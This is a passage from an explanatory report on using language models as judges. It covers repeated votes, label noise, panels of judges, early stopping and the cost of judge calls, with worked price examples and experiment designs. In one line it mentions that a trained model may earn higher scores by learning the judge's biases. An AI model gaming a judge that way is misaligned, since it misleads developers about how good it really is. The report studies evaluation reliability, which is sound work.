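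When the researchers reduced the number of samples to 10, 5 or 3, the trained models did about as well on two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and InFoBench. On a third, FollowBench, the gains became less consistent, with significant losses on content and situation constraints. They suggest that noisy scores are usually sufficient but that difficult, ambiguous constraints need more reliable ones.

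The experiment had no single-sample version, and even three samples remove much of the noise in a score. Changing the number of samples also changed which pairs were in the top 40%, so the effect on the labels cannot be separated from the effect on the selection. The judge also scored answers individually, and averaging 25 scores preserves small differences that a majority of pairwise verdicts would lose.

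In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed suspicious verdicts instead of repeating them. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers is consistent with all three verdicts. With four answers per prompt, such cycles appeared in 5% to 9% of cases for the judges they tested. Their method finds a ranking that agrees with most of the verdicts, discards those that contradict it, and uses the rest to reward the model being trained.

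Qwen3-14B, trained on 1,000 prompts five times with each method, scored 52.9% on a newer version of Arena-Hard when the contradictory verdicts were removed and 51.6% when all verdicts were used. Resolving the cycles at random also gave 51.6%, which suggests that the choice of verdicts mattered. But the 1.3-point difference has a standard error of about 0.7, so it could be due to chance. In a separate test of different judge prompts, removing the contradictory verdicts gave 51.8% and using all verdicts gave 50.6%, a similar gap.

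Liu and colleagues attribute the cycles mainly to random error, but a perfectly repeatable judge can also produce them, for example by preferring A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. They also did not test repeated voting, so their experiment does not show whether removing contradictions works better than voting.

Another approach is to remove pairs on which the judge disagrees with itself. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) judged 382 pairs twice and kept the 307 on which the verdicts agreed. A small model trained on 89 of these pairs won 18, lost 2 and tied 4 held-out comparisons. The researchers did not train a second model with the inconsistent pairs included, so it is unclear whether removing them helped. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) filtered tens of millions of pairs by agreement with reward models, not by repeated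 verdicts from the same judge.

*When Preferences Diverge* (2025) tested majority labels more directly, in image generation. It relabeled image pairs with the majority of five labels and retrained a model on them. This helped somewhat, but less than the paper's own method, which gives less weight to labels that seem to reflect a minority view.

### Isolating resampling noise

None of these experiments isolates the effect of drawing a different verdict from the same judge. Researchers could isolate it by taking 10,000 answer pairs, some with close human ratings and some with ratings far apart, and calling one judge 20 times on each pair. They would keep the answers in the same order so that position bias affected every set of labels equally. They would then train the same starting model on different sets of labels derived from these calls.

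| Training labels | What to compare them with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly drawn verdict per pair | Soft labels from all 20 calls | The cost of resampling noise |
| Majority verdicts | Soft labels from all 20 calls | The effect of ignoring how evenly the judge split |
| Single verdicts, without wavering comparisons | An equally large random selection of single verdicts | The benefit of removing unstable pairs |
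| Majority verdicts with random reversals | Single verdicts with the same share of reversals | Whether noise on close pairs does less harm |

Each training run with single verdicts should use a newly sampled set, because one set could be unusually good by chance. The researchers should test the trained models with human raters or on tasks with checkable answers, since the original judge might give a model higher scores for learning the judge's biases. If scores vary between training runs by about one point, as they did for Liu and colleagues, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% significance level would require about 16 runs of each version. Running the experiment at temperature zero and again at 1.0 would show whether the predicted losses, small for fixed settings and larger for sampling, occur in practice.

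## Whether the extra calls are worth their cost

Five votes can cost up to five times as much as one. Services charge by the token, and OpenAI has separate rates for input, cached input and output tokens. A judge's input is the instructions, the question and the two answers, and its output is the rationale and the verdict. Many models also write hidden reasoning before the visible reply. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026), a guide from a software vendor, lists these reasoning tokens at the output price, which is five times the input price.

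The cost of one verdict is therefore

R × [a × I + b × (O + H)]

where R is the number of votes, I the number of input tokens, O the visible output tokens, H the hidden reasoning tokens, and a and b the prices of an input and an output token. Judging every comparison in both orders doubles the total, unless the developer already planned an even number of votes and gives half of them to each order. For a panel, the bracket has a different value for each member, and the cost is the sum.

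### An example at list prices

Suppose the prompt has 2,000 tokens and the visible reply has 400. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices. Without hidden reasoning, one call to either model costs 3.2 cents, split evenly between input and output. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the same call costs 0.04 cents. OpenAI has charged the same prices for its small model, GPT-6 Luna.

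The panel in the table is Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5.5, which costs $2 and $10 per million tokens. The figures assume that all models count tokens the same way.

| Option | 10,000 comparisons, no hidden reasoning | With 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, one call | $320 | $1,120 |
| Panel of three, one call each | $88 | $308 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, five votes | $20 | $70 |

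One call to the strong judge costs the same as 80 votes from the small one. The panel is only 3.6 times cheaper than the strong judge, while PoLL was seven to eight times cheaper in 2024. The saving is smaller because Sonnet 5.5 accounts for 91% of the panel's cost. Adding a fourth small model would raise that cost by less than 5%.

### When votes share their costs

A developer can sometimes pay for the input only once by requesting several scores together, as Lail and Markham did. Five Haiku votes would then cost $12 per 10,000 comparisons instead of $20.

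Caching gives a similar saving across separate requests, because services charge less for a prompt they have already processed. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and, for Haiku 5.5, a tenth of the input price to reuse it. If the service caches prompts this short, the input for five votes costs 1.25 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.65 times the price of one prompt instead of five times, and the 10,000 comparisons cost about $13. Caching does not reduce the price of output, so it saves less when the judge reasons. With 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens per call, it lowers the bill by only about 10%.

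Changing the order of the answers also limits caching, since the two prompts match only up to the start of the first answer.

Extra votes don't have to add much delay, because the developer can send the calls in parallel and wait only for the slowest. If each call is equally likely to take any time between 2 and 6 seconds, one call takes 4 seconds on average, five parallel calls take 5.3, and five calls in a row take 20. However, parallel calls may lose the cache discount, because the service has to store the prompt before it can reuse it. Rate limits can also delay a large evaluation.

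Developers pay less per call if they can wait longer for results. Anthropic takes 50% off requests that developers let it process in bulk, and OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests with a two-hour completion window and 40% off those with an eight-hour window. These discounts make repeated votes more affordable, but they apply equally to single votes, so the money spent on repetition would still buy the same number of single-vote comparisons.

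### Dividing a budget between comparisons and votes

A developer who wants a precise win rate can spend money on more comparisons or on more votes per comparison. Let c be the cost of adding a comparison before anyone judges it, and v the cost of a vote. A budget of T then pays for N = T/(c + Rv) comparisons with R votes each. In the variance formula for a win rate, B stands for the variation between comparisons and W for the judge's noise. Substituting N gives

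Variance = (B + W/R)(c + Rv) / T

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on R. One is BvR, which grows with more votes, and the other is Wc/R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

R = √((c/v) × (W/B))

Zhou and colleagues give this rule for repeated runs on programming problems, and it applies equally to averaged verdicts. If a new comparison costs nothing beyond the vote itself, c and R are both zero, which in practice means one vote per comparison. This applies to a developer who has a large collection of answer pairs and can't afford to judge them all.

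In practice R must be a whole number. A second vote is worth its cost only if c/v is greater than 2B/W, which follows from comparing the variance at one vote with the variance at two. The table applies this condition to a win rate of 50%.

| Disagreement rate | W | B | Two votes beat one if a new comparison costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.225 | 18 votes |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 8 votes |
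| 20% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 3 votes |
| 33% | 0.167 | 0.083 | 1 vote |

Suppose a leaderboard has unused prompts, so adding a comparison requires only a new answer from the candidate model. At $40 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 4 cents. That is 1.25 times the price of a vote from Fable 5.2, so one vote per comparison is best at any disagreement rate up to 20%. The same answer costs 100 times as much as a Haiku vote, so at a disagreement rate of 5%, the formula gives 3.3, and three votes are best.

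For the same total budget, those three votes reduce the standard error of the win rate by only 2.4% compared with single votes. Zhou and colleagues also found that the exact number of runs matters little. Five runs were optimal on their benchmark if a problem cost about 73 to 88 times as much as a run. Using five runs instead of the optimum would widen the confidence interval by 1.3% if problems cost ten times that much, and by 9% if they cost a tenth of that.

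Zhou and colleagues think the better reason to repeat calls is to measure B and W, because single votes can't separate the two. They recommend a pilot with two or three runs, after which the developer can calculate whether further repetition is worthwhile and spend the rest of the budget on new problems.

A similar calculation applies to training labels. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of differing from the judge's majority verdict. Training on single votes then requires about 1.56 times as many pairs as training on labels that always match the majority. Taking three votes per pair lowers the chance to 2.8% and the multiple to 1.12. Three votes are therefore cheaper when an unjudged pair costs more than about four votes. This is easily the case for a developer who must generate two long answers per pair and uses a small judge. Single votes are cheaper when the judge is expensive or the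 developer has a stock of unused pairs.

### Stopping before the last vote

In a best-of-three vote, the third call can't change the result if the first two agree. A developer can therefore make two calls and request a third only if they differ. For a judge that never declares a tie, two calls differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so the average number of calls is

2 + 2p(1 − p)

In a best-of-three vote, the developer can skip the third call when the first two agree, because it can't change the verdict. In a best-of-five vote, the developer can stop as soon as one answer has three votes.

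| Verdict probability p | Average calls, best of three | Average calls, best of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.10 | 3.16 |
| 0.8 | 2.32 | 3.63 |
| 0.6 | 2.48 | 4.07 |
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 4.13 |

Since 2p(1 − p) is the disagreement rate, the average number of calls per comparison across a benchmark is 2 plus the average disagreement rate. At 5% disagreement, that is 2.05 calls, or 32% fewer than three. Most of the added cost over a single vote comes from the second call, which the developer has to make on every comparison to find the 5% where the two verdicts differ.

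Early stopping can conflict with the other ways of saving money. In the Haiku example, the input and the visible reply each cost 0.02 cents. Three separate calls cost 0.12 cents, and stopping early reduces the average to 0.082. Asking for three replies in one request costs 0.08 cents without any stopping rule. The cheapest method is to request two replies together and a third only if they differ, which costs 0.062 cents on average. Developers who use bulk discounts can do this in rounds, first collecting two votes on every comparison and then a third where the two differ.

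Some stopping rules keep sampling until the winner is reasonably certain, so close comparisons can use nearly all the calls. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict 99% of the time on 90 comparisons and 55% of the time on another ten. Returning the more frequent verdict with at least 95% probability takes one vote per comparison in the first group and a majority of about 270 votes in the second. The ten close comparisons would then take 2,700 of the 2,790 calls. If the judge is split because the answers are almost equally good, a developer gains very little from knowing which one it prefers 55% of the time. Developers can avoid these extra calls by limiting the number of votes per comparison and recording a tie when the limit is reached.

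However, a split vote doesn't show that the answers are close, since Yagubyan's experiment suggested that judges can also be inconsistent for other reasons. In those cases, a verdict from a better judge would be more useful than more votes from the same one. At the prices above, a developer could take two votes from Haiku and call Fable 5.2 only when they differ. This would cost $24 per 10,000 comparisons if the votes differed 5% of the time and $72 if they differed 20% of the time, compared with $320 for using Fable every time.

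Lail and Markham tried several ways of using the variation in a small model's scores to decide when to use a larger model, and they recommend none of them. In one version, they scored each response eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and, where the scores varied a lot, used scores from the larger GPT-5.4 instead. Replacing the scores of only some of the four responses rarely changed which response won, so most of the intermediate settings cost more without improving accuracy. Another version used the variation to decide how many scores to request from the larger model. It reached 74.9% accuracy and cost more than eight scores from the small model alone, which reached 79.2%.

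Part of this problem arises only when responses are scored one at a time, because in pairwise judging the stronger judge's verdict would replace the whole decision. The rest remains in pairwise judging, since variation among scores was only a weak sign of error. If a judge makes the same mistake in both calls, the stronger judge is never consulted.

### Deciding when a panel is large enough

In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) apply stopping to the design of a panel. They use items that people have already labeled to choose in advance which judges to call. Their method does not determine when to stop voting on an individual comparison.

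Zhu and colleagues ran every available judge on the labeled items. For each combination of verdicts, such as "judge 1 picks A and judge 2 picks B", they calculated how often each answer was correct and used these frequencies as the panel's prediction. Starting with an empty panel, they repeatedly added the judge that most reduced the average squared error of these predictions on separate validation items. They stopped when no remaining judge reduced the error by more than 0.005. They then repeated the search within groups of items, such as those designed to mislead judges in a particular way, to find judges worth calling only for one group.

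The pool usually contained seven judges, six of them small open models and the seventh DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table gives results on items not used to choose the panel, averaged over ten random splits of the data. Arena100K, LLMBar and RewardBench contain pairs of answers, while JailbreakBench tests whether judges recognize unsafe replies. The last column gives the lowest error among the methods that called all seven judges and learned weights for them.

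| Dataset | Calls per item | Accuracy | Accuracy of best single judge | Squared error | Squared error with all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 3.46 | 73.3% | 68.2% | 0.188 | 0.180 |
| RewardBench | 1.80 | 96.6% | 96.8% | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Arena100K | 1.00 | 62.6% | 62.6% | 0.232 | 0.229 |
| JailbreakBench | 2.29 | 85.3% | 83.5% | 0.109 | 0.107 |

The method saved between half and six sevenths of the calls. On LLMBar, Arena100K and JailbreakBench, its squared error was 2% to 4% higher than with all seven judges. On RewardBench it was 45% higher, so a developer who needs accurate probabilities there would have reason to use all seven. The extra 0.8 calls on RewardBench left accuracy about the same as with one judge.

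Zhu and colleagues also report that their panels were more accurate than a panel of all seven judges on these four datasets. That comparison is weak because seven judges choosing between two answers can produce 128 combinations of verdicts, and the LLMBar experiment had only 418 items for estimating how often each combination occurs. Many of those estimates would be poor, and an ordinary majority vote does not need them.

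Making more calls did not always improve accuracy. On LLMBar, raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.020 reduced the average number of calls to 2.00 and raised accuracy to 74.4%. On JailbreakBench, the same change left a single judge and lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 83.5%. Zhu and colleagues also tested a rule closer to ordinary early stopping, which called the best judge first and consulted another only when the prediction was uncertain. On LLMBar, this rule used 2.52 calls, compared with 3.46 for their own method, but had a higher squared error (0.211). On a set of mathematics problems, it did slightly better than their method at about the same cost.

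The labels may cost more than the calls they save. If each of the 418 LLMBar labels cost $1 and each judge call cost as much as a Haiku call in the earlier example, a developer would have to judge about 295,000 comparisons before the savings covered the labels. At the price of a Fable 5.2 call, about 3,700 comparisons would be enough. Labels that the developer needs anyway to check the judge add no cost.

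Exact copies of a judge add no new information. When four copies of one judge were added to the pool, the selection method ignored them. A method that called every judge and estimated its reliability made eleven calls instead of seven, and its squared error on LLMBar rose from 0.206 to 0.286 because it gave too much weight to the copied judge. A developer who repeats a deterministic judge alongside other judges also risks giving it too much weight.

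### More votes, a stronger judge or a clearer criterion

Lu and colleagues found no particular number of votes at which adding more stopped helping. They had Claude Opus 4.8 grade six financial models, each from a different AI system, on 23 criteria with scores of 0, 1 or 2. They collected 15 votes on each criterion and repeatedly drew smaller samples from those votes. They measured how often the combined score differed from its most common value, and how similarly two independent regradings ranked the six models.

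| Votes per criterion | Scores that differed | Rank correlation between regradings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 0.912 |
| 3 | 2.5% | 0.928 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 0.944 |
| 7 | 1.9% | 0.952 |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.976 |

Ten times as many calls removed about half of the changes. If every criterion had been equally unstable, three votes would have reduced the rate from 3.1% to about 0.3%, so the remaining changes must come from a few criteria on which the judge was nearly evenly split. The ranking was already fairly stable with one vote, when two regradings ordered an average of about 0.7 of the 15 pairs of models differently. With ten votes, the average was 0.2. Lu and colleagues chose five votes and describe the number as a choice about cost. For the 1,011 completed models in their main experiment, this meant up to about 116,000 calls instead of 23,000.

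These figures come from one judge scoring six models against written criteria, so pairwise verdicts may behave differently. Because the seven-vote and ten-vote samples were drawn from only 15 votes, their results look somewhat more stable than they would with fresh calls.

Changing the judge affected scores much more than adding votes did. When Lu and colleagues regraded part of the main experiment with GPT-5.6-sol, 26.5% of the scores changed. In a separate check, Claude's scores differed from the human experts' consensus in 13.3% of cases. Repeated voting could correct only differences caused by an unusual vote, and with a single-vote rate of 3.1% there can't have been many. Correcting the rest would require a better judge or clearer instructions, though some may be matters on which experts themselves disagree, as they did in 10.6% of cases.

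Supporters of repeated calls can argue that a stronger judge is often a worse purchase. In Lail and Markham's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 85.8% accuracy with eight scores and one added sentence of instructions. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 83.4% under the same conditions, at about four times the cost. A higher price therefore doesn't guarantee a better judge. The result is weaker evidence for repetition, because part of the gain came from breaking ties, and extra votes from Yang and colleagues' Qwen3 judges added almost no new information.

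A clearer criterion adds only a few input tokens to each call, so it is usually worth trying first. Its benefit depends on what the original instructions left out. In Lail and Markham's experiment, telling GPT-5.4 to focus on valid reasoning and a correct final answer raised its accuracy on mathematics from 61.2% to 73.2% with one score. Telling it to check every formatting constraint did not help with one score, perhaps because the judge was already checking for them, but unreliably. With eight scores, accuracy on those examples was 48.8% with the added instruction and 44.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

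The money could also be spent on longer reasoning. Lail and Markham turned hidden reasoning off in their experiment, but suggest that using it might reduce variation enough to replace repeated scoring. In the earlier example, 2,000 reasoning tokens raise the cost of a Haiku call from 0.04 to 0.14 cents, as much as three and a half calls without reasoning. Their experiment doesn't show whether reasoning or repeated scoring is more accurate.

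### A comparison at equal spending

Researchers could settle this with the same kind of test as for panels, comparing accuracy against human labels at equal cost. At the prices and reply lengths used above, 3.2 cents would pay for any of the following.

| Option | Calls for 3.2 cents |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, no hidden reasoning | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens | 1 |
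| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no hidden reasoning | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, no hidden reasoning | 2 each |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, 2,000 hidden reasoning tokens | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no hidden reasoning | 80 |

The researchers should test each option with ordinary instructions and with a clearer criterion that they write before seeing the test items. They should also repeat the test at several smaller budgets, because a small judge's accuracy will probably stop improving long before 80 votes. The money saved could then pay for human labels on the comparisons the judge most often gets wrong.

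Costs should be based on the tokens each judge used, including hidden reasoning and failed requests, since a judge with a low price per token may write much longer replies. Giving half a point for a tie would prevent an option from looking better merely because it produces fewer ties.
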